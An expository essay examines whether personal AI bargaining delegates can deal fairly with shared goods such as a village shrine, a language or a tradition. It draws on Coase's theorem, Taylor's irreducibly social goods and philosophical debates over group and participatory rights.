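# Goods that exist only for a group, and whether personal AI delegates can bargain over them

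## Personal AI delegates and the goods people can only have together

A personal AI delegate is an AI system that negotiates and makes agreements for one person, according to that person's preferences. Some economists and technologists expect such delegates to become common, and a few hope that people will then use private bargains to settle many conflicts that governments now settle with rules. Suppose a company wants to run a road past the shrine of a village of 1,000 people. Its agent contacts every villager's delegate at the same time and offers $3,000 for each villager's consent. Each delegate answers for its villager within seconds, based on how often she visits the shrine, how badly she needs the money and how she feels about lorries.

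Suppose that 900 delegates accept, 60 refuse at any price, and 40 reply that it depends on what everybody else does. The company now has 900 agreements, but it is not obvious what it has bought. A villager who signed gave up some quiet on her own visits, which she had the right to do. But the village also had a place where everyone gathered on the same days, as their grandparents had. It is much less clear that 900 separate signatures amount to a decision to give that up. The same doubt applies to languages, traditions and whole ways of life.

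### Why bargaining might become cheap

People rarely strike deals like the road company's today because making the deal would cost more than it is worth. Economists call the costs of making a deal transaction costs. They include finding the people concerned, learning what they want, agreeing terms, writing a contract and checking that everyone keeps it. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* that AI agents could cut these costs dramatically. Part of their reasoning is that human negotiators are impatient because their attention is scarce, whereas software is limited by computing power, so an agent can start early, run many negotiations at once and keep them going for months.

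In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, an essay written in a personal capacity while he led a policy team at Google DeepMind, Krier guesses that work which costs $10,000 in legal fees today might cost pennies in future. At today's price, 1,000 contracts with villagers would cost $10 million in fees before anyone received a payment, but at pennies each the fees would hardly matter. Krier imagines a delivery truck whose agent faces a higher charge on a street where a child has asthma, and either pays the residents or takes another route. ARIA, a British state funding agency, borrows the example in *Scaling Trust* (2026), the thesis of a research programme that it says has nearly £50 million in funding. Nobody today would draft a contract over two pence worth of pollution, so the street is either closed to vehicles or open to all of them.

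The AI company Anthropic has already run a small trial with real people and real belongings, *Project Deal* (2026). It recruited 69 of its employees, had its Claude model interview each of them for less than ten minutes, and gave each person's agent $100 to spend. The agents then haggled for a week in December 2025 without consulting anybody, and struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in all. In parallel runs, the company gave some people a weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, and the median price was $12. People with the weaker model rated their deals no less fair than others rated theirs.

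The trial is good evidence that delegates can haggle competently over items such as a snowboard or a bag of ping-pong balls. It gives little guidance about a shrine, because every item had one owner who could hand it over without asking anyone, and the participants were volunteers from a single office. The finding about weaker models seems relevant to the village, though only by inference. A road company can probably afford a better agent than a villager can, and the villager might never notice the difference.

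Easier bargaining can also create new problems. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of job applications. When an agent can write a tailored letter for almost nothing, employers receive so many letters that they find it harder to pick the right person. They treat the net effect on welfare as an open empirical question. The 60 villagers who refused could have a similar problem, since a company that spends almost nothing on making an offer can repeat it every day.

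### Coase's theorem

The economic argument behind these hopes goes back to Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), which begins with firms whose actions harm others, such as a factory that gives off smoke. Coase argued that the harm runs in both directions and that the economic problem is to avoid the more serious harm. In the shrine case, the road harms the people who use the shrine, but stopping the road harms the company and its future customers.

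According to Coase's theorem, if everyone's rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, the people affected will reach an efficient result, whoever held the right at the start. "Efficient" means that no further deal could make someone better off without making someone else worse off. Both conditions are necessary because without clear rights nobody knows who should pay whom, and with high bargaining costs a deal that would benefit both sides may never happen.

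Suppose the route past the shrine is worth $5 million more to the company than the next best route, and the villagers would together accept $3 million to put up with it. If the villagers have the right to block the road, the company pays them between $3 million and $5 million and builds it. If the company has the right to build, the villagers could offer at most $3 million to keep it away, which is too little, so it builds anyway. The company builds the same road in both cases, and the initial right only changes who ends up richer.

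Now suppose the villagers would want $8 million to accept the road but could raise only $1 million to stop it. If they hold the right, the road is not built, because the company will not pay $8 million. If the company holds the right, the road is built, because $1 million is not enough to buy it off. Each outcome is efficient in the economist's sense, but the starting right determines which one occurs. *The Coase Theorem at Sixty* (Medema 2020) splits the theorem into two claims. The first is that rational parties who bargain at no cost will always reach some efficient result. The second is that they will reach the *same* result under any starting rights, but this requires further conditions. These include that a lack of wealth does not stop people from registering how much they value something, and that their preferences are such that moving money from one person to another does not change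 which use of the disputed thing is efficient.

Medema also shows how much the theorem now differs from what Coase argued. George Stigler, a colleague of Coase's at Chicago, named it in a 1966 textbook, and dozens of versions now exist, many inconsistent with one another. Coase regarded costless bargaining as a useful fiction, and spent about two thirds of his article on a world in which markets, firms and governments all cost something to run. People who propose using software to make bargaining nearly free are thus trying to create a condition that Coase assumed for the sake of argument.

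Even with complete success, someone would still have to decide whether the villagers start with a right to an undisturbed shrine or the company starts with a right to build. Bargaining cannot decide this because it requires those rights to be settled first. Krier accepts this and calls the starting allocation of rights "a constitutional choice, not a technicality". He would begin with the rights that existing law recognises and leave changes to democratic politics. He also thinks that some community matters call for equal votes instead of prices.

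### Goods produced together and goods enjoyed together

Economists call a good public if no member of a group can be excluded from it (it is non-excludable) and one member's use does not diminish it (it is non-rival). A street lamp is the textbook example. It lights the pavement for everyone who walks by, and one walker's use of the light leaves as much for the next. But each household would like the others to pay for the lamp, which is why markets tend to undersupply public goods.

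*Do We Have a Right to Common Goods?* (Marmor, 2001) gives reasons to be careful about calling a language or a shrine a public good. It separates three questions: whether it takes a group to produce a good, whether many people can use it without getting in each other's way, and whether anyone can enjoy it alone.

One person can put up a street lamp, and one person can enjoy its light. A person can also enjoy clean air alone, but in a polluted city thousands of drivers and factories have to limit their emissions to produce it. (In remote countryside, as Marmor notes, nobody has to produce it.) A conversation takes two people, who produce and enjoy it in the same act and can't divide it into shares to enjoy separately.

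Two people having a conversation can exclude everyone else, so their conversation is not a public good in the economist's sense. Whether a good is public therefore doesn't determine whether it is shared in any deep way. Marmor groups conversation with culture, national heritage, solidarity and the conviviality of a party (an example he takes from the philosopher Jeremy Waldron), and calls them common goods. Others speak of participatory goods, meaning goods that consist in a joint activity.

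The difference affects what delegates could do. Marmor writes about rights, not bargaining by software, so this is an inference, though it looks fairly safe. Delegates could probably get a street lamp built by finding out what the light is worth to each household and collecting contributions. They might do the same for cleaner air, with many more parties. Money helps much less with a conversation. A delegate can pay someone to turn up and talk, but if its principal wanted a friend who wished to talk to her, the payment would not provide one.

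### A language, a sacred place, a tradition and a way of life

Four examples will recur, because they raise different difficulties.

A living language has no location and no owner. Anyone may learn it, and each new speaker makes it more useful to the rest, so it is the opposite of a scarce resource. It survives only as long as people use it with one another. Marmor observes that most goods of this kind arise as if by an invisible hand, from the actions of people who did not intend to create them. Speakers, for example, keep a language alive while talking about everyday matters.

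A sacred place is a piece of land with boundaries, very often a legal owner, and neighbours who want to use it for something else. A pilgrim can pray there alone, so it depends less on other people than a language does. Problems arise when somebody proposes to divide the place, move it or pay for it.

Time is the main difficulty with a tradition's continuity. People who care about it want someone to perform the ceremony this year, but they also want the ceremony to come down from earlier performers and pass to later ones. At any given moment, most of those performers are dead or unborn, so they can't instruct a delegate.

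A shared way of life has many parts, such as the work people do, the food they eat, their feast days, and who looks after whose children. A fishing village can lose its dance hall and remain the same place, and it can probably lose its Sunday market too. After enough losses it becomes a different place, though no single loss changed it, so it is hard to say how much harm any one bargain does.

The four overlap in practice. The village shrine is a sacred place, the festival held there continues a tradition, and people may say its prayers in a language they use for little else.

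### What a bargain between individuals takes for granted

When two people haggle over a bicycle, several things are true that neither needs to mention. The selection and order of the five listed here are this report's own. The existing literature discusses each one, mostly without reference to AI.

1. Each party has a stake that she can state separately. The bicycle's buyer can name her top price without knowing what anyone else thinks of bicycles. The 40 villagers who answered "it depends" could not do this, because a shrine that the others have abandoned is worth less to them.

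2. The object can be divided, or its cost can. Ten households can each pay a tenth of a street lamp. The company can divide $3 million into 1,000 payments, but it cannot route the road past 900 villagers' shares of the shrine and spare the rest.

3. The holders will accept something else in exchange. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), which tests how AI agents bargain with each other, makes the standard point that a dispute over one resource only moves it from one side to the other, while a bargain over several can leave both better off. That works if each side has some rate at which it would swap one thing for another. The 60 villagers who refused at any price have no such rate, at least for money.

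4. Those who sign have the authority to give the thing up. The seller owns the bicycle. No villager owns the festival, and it is doubtful that 900 of them together own it either. They may need a group agent, meaning an organised group that forms its own positions by a set procedure and can be bound by them.

5. The good survives the separate choices. A bicycle is the same bicycle after the sale. A language may not last if enough families each decide, for good reasons of their own, to raise their children in another one.

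The first of these is partly a practical problem. Shahidi and colleagues expect delegates to do better where preferences are simple. A house seller mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, while a buyer cares about dozens of things, and small errors in reporting them add up. A villager's feelings about her shrine are surely more like the buyer's preferences. The economics blog Knowledge Problem adds that people often discover what they want only by seeing results. That is a problem when the result is a finished road, which is hard to change. Anthropic's agents made mistakes even when trading household belongings, and bought one man the same snowboard he already owned.

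Better interviews might fix that, but they would not help if the value of some goods cannot be broken down into benefits to individuals. The philosopher Charles Taylor holds this view about the goods he calls irreducibly social. Marmor disagrees. He thinks the conviviality of a party is good for the guests, not for the party, and that something I cannot enjoy alone may still be good for me as an individual. If he is right, each villager has her own stake, though its size may depend on what her neighbours do.

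Even Krier, an enthusiast, concedes on the third assumption that his system cannot price what is non-negotiable. He has in mind weapons that could kill millions, which he leaves to the state. He does not say whether a shrine could also be non-negotiable.

The fifth can fail even when bargaining takes no time, money or effort. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models firms that replace workers with AI. Each firm keeps all the savings from its own layoffs, but the laid-off workers then spend less, which hurts every firm's sales. With N equal firms, the firm that laid them off bears only 1/N of the resulting loss, so all the firms automate more than is good for them as a group. The paper also considers giving each worker an AI agent that bargains for her. It finds that this would reduce the excess automation but not eliminate it, because the harm left out of the bargain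 falls on rival firms that are not party to the deal.

A pact among the firms does better, but in the model only a pact that includes every firm removes the excess. If 900 of 1,000 firms join, even the members' own excess is still about a tenth of its original size, and each member gains by breaking the pact. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that the obstacle is incentives, not transaction costs. They studied jobs in an industry, so applying their result to a village's language is an inference. The two cases are still closely alike, because a family that switches to the national language gets the full benefit and bears only a small part of the loss to those who still speak the old one.

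The result depends on the firms being unable to observe each other's automation or hold each other to promises about it. Delegates might change that. ARIA wants agents to be able to make binding commitments that others can verify. That seems feasible for a payment or a road closure. It is harder to see how it would work for a promise to keep speaking a language at home, since checking it would mean monitoring a family's private conversations.

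## Taylor's argument that some goods are irreducibly social

Even if delegates could check every promise to speak a language at home, they would still need to know what the language is worth to the person they act for. Charles Taylor counts culture and language among what he calls irreducibly social goods. If he is right about such goods, nobody can find out what the language is worth by asking about one person at a time. He made this argument in "Irreducibly Social Goods" (1990), reprinted in his book *Philosophical Arguments* (1995). He was writing about economics and political philosophy, so applying his argument to AI delegates is an inference.

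### Welfarism

Taylor argues against welfarism, the view that the goodness of a state of affairs depends only on how well off the individuals in it are. A welfarist comparing two towns cares about their customs only so far as they affect somebody's life. Utilitarians are welfarists who add up everyone's welfare and prefer the larger total. Other welfarists also care how evenly people share welfare.

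Helfer and Camati (2019), in *Bens irredutivelmente sociais como pressuposto para a defesa de direitos coletivos*, set out three assumptions that Taylor finds in the utilitarian version. The first is that an act is right or wrong because of its consequences. The second is that consequences are good to the extent that they make people happy or satisfied. The third is that satisfaction always belongs to individuals, so every good must in the end be a good for some individual. Taylor calls this third assumption atomism and wants to refute it. Helfer and Camati find it odd that he blames only utilitarians for it, because philosophers who base the state on a social contract also start from separate individuals.

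Vuille's master's thesis at the University of Neuchâtel, *La notion taylorienne de bien irréductiblement social* (2013), turns the dispute into a test of whether a good is reducible. Suppose four friends hire a car for a holiday. We can describe this as good for each of them or as good for the group. The good is reducible if calling it good for the group adds nothing to saying that it is good for each friend. Hiring the car is clearly reducible, since it could hardly be good for the group if it were good for none of the friends. If a good is irreducibly social, calling it good for the group would have to add something.

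### Dams and armies

Taylor agrees that many shared goods are reducible, and he calls these convergent. His examples are national defence and a dam. Suppose a dam saves three farms $2,000, $3,000 and $5,000 a year in flood damage. The dam is worth $10,000 a year to them together, and its value consists entirely of these three savings. It may be impossible to list everyone who benefits from an army, but Taylor thinks this makes no difference in principle, because an army is also good only for what it does for individual people.

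The farmers share a dam because protecting each farm separately would cost too much. Taylor imagines being rich enough to surround his own land with a force field that keeps flood water out. The force field would give him the same good as the dam. The dam is a public good only because of what engineers can build and what it costs, so being a public good in the economist's sense does not make a good irreducibly social.

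### Single sentences and whole languages

Taylor's case against atomism starts with language. He distinguishes plain events, which can happen without any shared background of meaning, from meaning events, which cannot. A Neolithic village had too few workers to build a pyramid, but might have built one with more. A Neolithic farmer in Syria could not have called a neighbour sophisticated for a different reason. Her language had no such word and no way of distinguishing sophisticated people from others, so nothing she said could have counted as that claim.

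Taylor borrows two terms from the Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure to explain this. Parole is a particular act of speech, such as one person saying "il pleut" on a Tuesday morning. Langue is the whole system of words and rules that gives the act its meaning.

Taylor holds that a language (langue) is not the sum of the acts of speech (parole) in it. A recording of every French sentence that anyone spoke last year would include slips of the tongue and omit countless sentences that any speaker would accept. To tell the slips from the correct sentences, a listener needs the rules that French speakers hold one another to, and no speaker can set those rules alone. But Taylor does not imagine French existing apart from its speakers. A language stays alive only while people speak it, and they change it as they speak.

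Taylor extends the point from speech to social life. A cross on a piece of paper is a vote only among people who know what voting is and can tell a valid vote from foul play. Someone who acts as a voter or a judge therefore relies on a shared practice, just as a speaker relies on a langue.

Vuille thinks Taylor conflates two kinds of case here. A man who waves has not greeted anyone if nobody in his society treats a raised hand as a greeting. But a man who feeds a lion has done something brave even if his society has no concept of bravery. If bravery can exist without the concept, then some of the goods Taylor credits to a culture may depend on that culture less than he supposes.

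A welfarist can accept almost all of this argument about language. She can agree that no individual makes a language and still hold that a language is good because of what it does for each speaker. Taylor therefore needs a further argument to get from his claim about meaning to a claim about value.

### From a condition of good things to a good in itself

Taylor begins with things that individuals value, such as authentic self-expression, the experience of certain works of art, or dealing with other people frankly and as equals. People can value these things as they do only against the background of a particular culture. Frankness between equals, he suggests, might have seemed incomprehensible or even wrong in medieval Japan. If these things are good, then "other things being equal" the culture that makes them possible is good too, and anyone who wants more of them has a reason to preserve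 it.

Taylor rejects the welfarist reply that this makes a culture valuable for its effects, as a dam is. He argues that farmers could get flood protection from some other device, so the dam and its benefit are separate things. But a certain kind of self-sacrificing heroism is possible only in a culture where people can conceive of it. He concludes that calling the heroism good already means calling the culture good in itself. He adds that a culture belongs to a society as a whole, so the idea of a private culture makes no sense, though one person could have a private force field.

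In the teaching notes *Charles Taylor, Philosophical Arguments (1995) Notes, Questions & Answers*, Rothfork applies this reply to physics, music and sport. People find out what such a practice is worth by spending years on it, and those years change them. They cannot first decide what benefit they want and then look for the most efficient way to get it.

Taylor moves too quickly from the claim that these goods could not exist without a culture to the claim that the culture is good in itself. Vuille points out that coffee, films and music all need matter, which nothing could replace, yet nobody values matter for its own sake. When he admires a painting, he admires the painting and not the culture that made it possible. Taylor might answer that matter is a condition of everything, good or bad, whereas particular goods need a particular culture. But particular evils need a particular culture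 too. A code of honour, for example, makes both heroism and duels conceivable. Taylor's phrase "other things being equal" allows for this, but then we have to weigh a culture's good products against its bad ones, much as we judge a dam by its effects.

Vuille also denies that everyone in a society must benefit from its culture. A despot can withhold schooling, property and political freedom from his subjects and keep the benefits of the country's institutions for his own family. This objection seems weaker, because even a family that monopolises the benefits could not have those institutions if nobody else took part in them.

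A more modest claim survives, which is that some goods have no substitute. For a negotiator, this may matter as much as whether a good is valuable in itself. A company that removes a farmer's dam can compensate the farmer with pumps, which do the same job. It has nothing equivalent to offer someone who wants to keep telling jokes in French to people who find them funny.

### Good for me and for you, or good for us

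Taylor's argument for another kind of irreducibly social good depends on what he calls a common understanding, and does not depend on background conditions in the same way. He illustrates common understanding in a different essay. Two strangers sit opposite each other in a stifling train, mopping their foreheads. Each knows that the other is hot, and each knows that the other knows it. Then one says that it's hot, and the other agrees. Neither has learned anything, but they are now facing the heat together. Taylor calls their experience convergent before the remark and common after it. People can also make an experience common without words, as when two people dancing or pulling a two-handed saw have to find a shared rhythm.

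Taylor draws the same line between goods. If you and I each enjoyed the same film on television last night, the film was good for me and for you, whereas a friendship between us is good for us together. Taylor thinks that a friendship is good only if the friends share an understanding that they have it and that it is valuable, and that love is in danger when the partners seem no longer to value it in the same way. A friendship is also a participatory good, but Taylor requires this shared understanding as well as joint activity. Two colleagues can work together smoothly for years without either of them thinking that the relationship matters.

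Hoipkemier (2018) uses Taylor's phrase "for us" to explain what a common good is, and holds that every common good is one that a particular community aims to achieve together. In the village with the shrine, the shade of the trees would be good for each visitor, while the festival might be good "for us". A villager who came for the shade would not mind whether anyone else liked it, but she would probably mind a great deal to learn that her neighbours came to the festival only out of politeness.

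Vuille asks whether "good for us" adds anything to "good for me and good for you", and considers two readings. Taylor may mean that a common experience no longer belongs to the two people separately, which Vuille calls absurd because each passenger in the train is still hot. Or Taylor may mean only that people who have acknowledged something to each other naturally say "we". On that reading, a friendship is good for the pair exactly when it is good for both friends, so it is no more irreducible than the hired car. Vuille ends up doubting that anything fits the definition. Marmor's view of who benefits from a party's conviviality also supports this doubt.

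Vuille then proposes his own definition, which seems more useful than either reading. He observes that friendship, love, parties and sporting contests can each be good for one person only if they are also good for somebody else. A guest has fun at a party because the other guests are having fun, and a race is exciting only if the rivals want to win. The hired car is different, because a friend who wants to reach the coast benefits from it even if the other three hate driving. On this account, every benefit still goes to an individual, but nobody can say how large one person's benefit is without referring to the others. Vuille admits that his definition does not support the political and moral conclusions that Taylor wanted to draw.

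### Groups without group minds

Keba (2010), in *Charles Taylor and the Possibility of Individualism about Identity*, insists that Taylor is not a collectivist in the sense of believing that a group is a kind of person with a welfare of its own. Readers often take claims about goods "for us" to mean this. Taylor objects to studying a society by breaking it down into separate individuals, but he does not claim that collective persons exist. He knows that atomists will suspect him of believing in a group spirit, and he rejects any such belief. When he says that two friends form a "we", he means that they understand something together.

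This limits what anyone can infer from the essay. A shared understanding among 1,000 villagers does not give them a spokesman, a procedure for making decisions or a right against the road company. Helfer and Camati go beyond the claim about value by arguing that only a cultural community as such can enjoy social goods, and that this supports collective rights. Taylor also draws political conclusions, including autonomy for Quebec. Those conclusions need premises about rights and politics as well as the claim that some goods are irreducibly social.

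### Must every good be good for someone?

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas rejects the category of irreducibly social goods in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003). As Keba reports the argument, Kukathas starts from the premise that a thing can be valuable only if it is at some point valuable to someone. He holds that groups consist of their members and have no interests apart from theirs, and that even people who live together enjoy goods individually. So if a culture or a language is good, it must be good for individuals, and talk of goods that belong to the group itself is a mistake. The premise is close to what the philosopher Michael Hartney calls value individualism, the view that only the lives of individuals have ultimate value.

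Keba thinks this misses Taylor's point, because Taylor can accept that all goods are good for individuals. On Keba's reading, Taylor claims only that we cannot understand the value of some goods for individuals if we study those individuals in isolation. Two dancers each enjoy the dance, but a full account of what one enjoys has to mention the other.

The reply works, but it makes Taylor's thesis milder than parts of his essay suggest. He denies that all goods are "in the last analysis the goods of individuals", which fits Keba's reading only if he means individuals considered one by one. If he meant more, Kukathas could fairly ask who receives the part of the value that no individual receives, and it is hard to see how Taylor could answer without the collective person he rejects. On the milder reading, Taylor and Kukathas agree about who benefits but disagree about whether we can describe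 each person's benefit separately, and only that disagreement affects how a delegate would do its job.

### Does it make sense to stop at culture?

Keba's own objection is different. He takes Taylor to argue that if human agency (the capacity to choose and act) is good, then whatever makes it possible, including culture, must also be good. But culture has conditions too, including natural facts. One society may see death as a release from suffering and another as a defeat, but both are interpreting the biological fact that bodies stop working. That fact also limits how they can interpret it, since no culture could regard death as salty. If the conditions of a good thing are themselves good, the case for calling these natural facts good is at least as strong as the case for calling culture good, so Keba considers it arbitrary to stop at culture.

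Keba anticipates the reply that people know the world only through their culture, so nothing outside culture could count as a condition. The political theorist Bhikhu Parekh comes close to this view when he writes that even death means different things in different societies. Keba grants that culture colours how people see the facts, but denies that the facts therefore have no influence on what people think.

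The objection damages one step of the argument by showing, as Vuille's example of matter does, that a thing does not become valuable in itself merely because something good depends on it. But Keba goes too far if he means that there is no good reason to pay special attention to culture. People can keep French alive or let it die, but they cannot choose whether human beings are mortal. Anyone deciding what to protect can sensibly start with the conditions that human decisions affect. These include some natural conditions, such as clean water, which Taylor could add without excluding culture.

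Keba doubts that a more consistent version of Taylor's view would be useful. Someone who valued every condition of choice, natural and cultural, would get no guidance about what to do. She would also need her fellow citizens to agree about what nature requires. Aristotle could assert that men are by nature superior to women because his audience already believed it, but a divided modern society has few such shared beliefs. These objections count against a complete political programme based on Taylor's argument, but have less force against the smaller claim that a particular language is valuable to the people who speak it.

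Keba concludes only that an individualist account of identity is still possible, and he says that he has not directly contested Taylor's claim that social goods are more than sums of individual goods. His objection also does not apply to friendship. Taylor calls friendship irreducibly social because of what the friends understand together, so his argument does not require tracing its conditions back to a stopping point.

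### What French is worth to one speaker

Suppose a city is deciding whether to go on supporting French, and it asks each resident's delegate what the language is worth to that resident. Claire speaks French and English, and her delegate can easily answer part of the question. Claire earns $4,000 a year more because she can work in both languages, and she would pay $200 a year for a French radio station. These are convergent benefits, like a farmer's saving on flood damage.

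The delegate could also try to estimate how much worse off Claire would be if she alone lost her French, perhaps after an illness. Her friends would still speak it to each other, and she could try to learn it again from them. If everyone stopped speaking French, she would still know it but have nobody to use it with. These are different losses, so even if 10,000 delegates each accurately reported what their principals would lose by forgetting French alone, the total would not measure the loss if everyone stopped speaking it.

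A better question would be what Claire would lose if French disappeared from the city. Her delegate could try to answer, but it would need information about how much her friends and neighbours care about the language. If part of what she values is that they treasure it together, her loss depends on their attitudes, and their attitudes may depend on hers. Separate interviews could miss this even if everyone answered honestly. If Taylor is right that people learn what is worth having partly from their culture, Claire's view of what she would lose also comes partly from the language the city is asking about.

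Taylor's argument does not make French infinitely valuable or protect it from every compromise. He says that a culture is good only other things being equal, and a city may have to choose between a French theatre and a hospital ward. His argument also does not rule out bargaining over irreducibly social goods. Galston's *The Common Good* describes the common good as both resting on inherently social goods and reflecting the outcome of bargaining. Delegates might well arrange for French speakers to share the cost of a theatre, or for a firm to hold one meeting a week in French. To do this, they need to know what each person would contribute or put up with, but not the total value of the language.

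People already bargain this way within relationships they would never sell. Two friends can haggle over the rent of a shared flat, or agree to live in different cities for a year because one has found a better job, without putting a price on the friendship. A deal to give up French altogether would be different, because it is unclear who would have the authority to sign it.

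## Who can hold, and give up, a right to a shared good?

If a neighbour has promised Claire not to practise the drums after ten at night, Claire can release him from the promise, but her sister cannot. Similarly, a party to a bargain can generally sell or waive a right only if she holds it or has authority from whoever does. A delegate that signs away its principal's claim to a quiet shrine may therefore be selling something the principal had no power to sell.

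Philosophers and lawyers have argued since the 1980s about who holds rights to shared goods. They mostly had minority cultures and governments in mind, so the conclusions below about what an AI delegate can agree to are inferences from their arguments.

They also disagree about what a right is. On the choice theory, Claire's right consists in her power to decide whether her neighbour must keep quiet. On the interest theory, she has a right if her well-being is a good enough reason to put him under a duty, whether or not she can cancel that duty. A baby has a right to food on the interest theory, but nobody thinks the baby could sell it. Most of the writers below use the interest theory, so a buyer needs to show both that a villager holds a right and that the villager has the power to give it up.

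Some rights at the shrine belong to each villager. No one may stop her from walking there, praying there or joining the festival. The political theorist Peter Jones, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights* entry, warns against calling a right a group right merely because only members have it. If each member of an indigenous minority may fish in certain waters, each holds that right as an individual. The dispute is about a different right, the right to have the festival continue. Jones compares a musician's right to play in an orchestra with the orchestra's right to play as an orchestra.

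### Réaume's argument for group rights

The legal philosopher Denise Réaume argued in articles of 1988 and 1994 that only a group can hold a right to the festival itself. She coined the term "participatory good", and her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A participatory good consists in a joint activity.
2. Nobody can enjoy such a good alone, because enjoying it means taking part with others.
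3. A person can have a right, as an individual, only to something she can enjoy as an individual.
4. So if anyone has a right to a participatory good, a group has it.

Réaume allows that a factory owner who pollutes a town's air may violate each resident's right separately, because each person can enjoy clean air alone. She finds participatory aspects in sharing a language and belonging to a religious community, but she does not claim that people have a right to every participatory good.

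Réaume defends group rights that hold against outsiders, who must not prevent or disrupt the shared activity and may have to help it continue. A national government, for example, might have to maintain arrangements that let a minority go on using its language. She rejects rights against the group's own members, such as a right to French conversation that might entitle French speakers to make a reluctant member speak French at dinner, because they would burden people too heavily. Some participatory goods also require people to take part willingly.

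On this account, the village could demand that the road company leave the festival alone, but not that any villager attend. A villager's delegate could therefore presumably accept money for her to stay away. The company could get around the group right by paying 900 people to stay at home on feast days, and after a few years there might be no festival left to protect. Réaume could reply that these payments are interference by an outsider. But people also leave villages for better-paid jobs, and few would say that their new employers had violated the village's rights.

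### When many small interests add up

In *Can communal goods be human rights?* (1987), Jeremy Waldron also denied that individuals can have rights to what he called communal goods. The paper considers proposals to add peace, economic development and a healthy environment to the list of human rights. As Marmor reports the argument, Waldron holds that a person has a right to something only if her interest in it is important enough on its own to justify a duty. A communal good has worth for the members together, so he thinks no member has a separate interest that could justify one.

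Marmor thinks a shared good can still be good for one person, and replies that this person's interest in it may matter enough to justify a duty. This seems right. A widow who looks forward to the village festival all year may care about it more than about many things she has an individual legal right to.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz reached collective rights by another route in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), starting from the interests of individuals. He set three conditions for a collective right:

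- The interests of human beings justify putting somebody under a duty.
- Those are interests that individuals have, as members of a group, in a public good, and the right to that good serves them as members.
- No single member's interest is enough to justify the duty by itself.

Jones illustrates this with a city whose traffic endangers pedestrians. One pedestrian's safety could not oblige the city to build a network of walkways, but the safety of all might. The pedestrians share only an interest, with no council or common culture, and Jones thinks that is enough. In the shrine case, the detour would cost the company $5 million. One villager's interest in the festival could hardly justify that burden, but the interests of 1,000 villagers might.

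Raz accepts that the size of a group affects whether it has a right and how weighty the right is. Jones finds this hard to avoid for languages, because public services in a minority language cost money, and it would be strange to ignore how many people speak it. Réaume and others are uneasy about letting numbers create rights. One attraction of rights is that they protect a person from losing out whenever enough others would gain.

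If Raz is right about numbers, one villager's sale can affect whether the others still have anything to sell. Suppose 900 villagers take the company's money and worship elsewhere. Whether the remaining 100 still have a right depends on whether their interests can justify a $5 million detour. If they can't, the right has lapsed, even though the 100 never agreed to give it up and nobody had authority to end it. Raz also allows outsiders' interests to count, as when the public's interest in news helps to justify a journalist's right to protect her sources. Pilgrims from other towns might therefore help to preserve the villagers' right.

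### Rights that one speaker can hold

Réaume's argument depends heavily on her claim that people can have individual rights only to what they can enjoy as individuals. Morauta (2005), in *Rights and Participatory Goods*, rejects the resulting ban on individual rights to participatory goods and describes two kinds of right that the ban does not cover.

An actualization right is a right to have the joint activity take place. If Claire had an actualization right to speak French, other people would have a duty to speak French with her. Morauta doubts that anyone has this right, because one speaker's interest is probably too weak to justify such a duty. An official may have to address Claire in French because it is the official language, but if English became the official language, he would owe her a duty to speak English instead.

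Morauta sees no reason why every participatory good should depend on people taking part voluntarily. He imagines Stephen, a trumpeter in a jazz trio, who is exhausted and would have to play a borrowed trumpet. Stephen turns up only because of his obligations to the other players and the record label. The trio still improvises as well as ever, so the good does not depend on his playing voluntarily, and another member could have a right that he play. Morauta thinks some village ceremonies are similar. If a villager has agreed to lead this year's procession, the others can reasonably insist that she come.

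He also answers the objection that one person's interest could never justify making others take part. An individual can hold a right even when it takes several people's interests to justify it. For example, the parent of a severely disabled child may have a right to financial support based partly on the child's interests, when the parent's own interests might not have been enough.

A conditional right is more modest. Claire has a conditional right to speak French if she may speak it with anyone who chooses to speak it with her, but nobody has a duty to do so. Morauta compares this with the right to marry, which does not oblige anybody to accept a proposal. He thinks conditional rights are common and important, and protect much of what people care about in participatory goods.

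Delegates could sell conditional rights quite easily, which is a reason for caution. Suppose Claire and Luc are the only French speakers in an office, and the employer pays Claire $500 a year to use only English at work. She has sold something of her own and broken no duty to Luc, who still has the right to speak French with anyone willing. But he now has no one in the office to speak it with, and he was not a party to the deal.

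In *Group Rights, Participatory Goods, and Language Policy*, Goemans (2018) tries to settle the dispute by distinguishing threshold actions, which are necessary to produce a participatory good, from surplus actions, which are not. He sides with Réaume on threshold actions and with Morauta on surplus ones. He concludes that groups as well as individuals should hold rights to such goods, and that minority languages whose speakers live among a majority should have standing to sue.

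The distinction seems useful for the shrine too. If a procession needs 30 people and 200 usually come, 170 could drop out without ending it. To sell only a surplus place, a delegate would have to know how many others were selling at the same time.

### Equal standing among the members

Jones accepts that Morauta has found a gap in Réaume's argument. He thinks nothing in the structure of a participatory good prevents one person from having a right to it. People assume that only a group could hold the right because they also assume that its members are moral equals.

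He asks the reader to imagine that only one citizen had a right that the nation govern itself. Her compatriots would then live in a self-governing country because she was entitled to it, and she would have a right over their lives that they lacked. Most people would find this unacceptable. One member might care more than the rest, but in a group of any size her interest is unlikely to be so exceptional that she alone should hold the right.

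A case Jones discusses elsewhere supports his diagnosis. He imagines a sacred site whose culture has only one surviving member. This person could well have an individual right to the site, because the right would not slight anyone of equal standing. If a second member turned up, an exclusive right would be much harder to defend, even though the site had not changed.

For the shrine, this means that no single villager's delegate could release the company on behalf of all. It leaves open how the villagers should decide together. A unanimity rule and a majority vote both treat them as equals, the first by giving each a veto and the second by giving each one vote.

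### "Their" right or "its" right

A group's right can be corporate, meaning that it belongs to the group as a single entity with its own moral standing, or collective, meaning that the individuals in the group hold it jointly and none of them holds it alone. Jones proposed these labels because many authors use "collective" for both.

A football club shows why someone might want the corporate version. The club aims to win, so it has an interest in dropping a player who has lost form. The player shares that interest as a member, though he would personally rather play. The club also remains the same club after he leaves. These facts are hard to describe as a sum of what the current members want for themselves.

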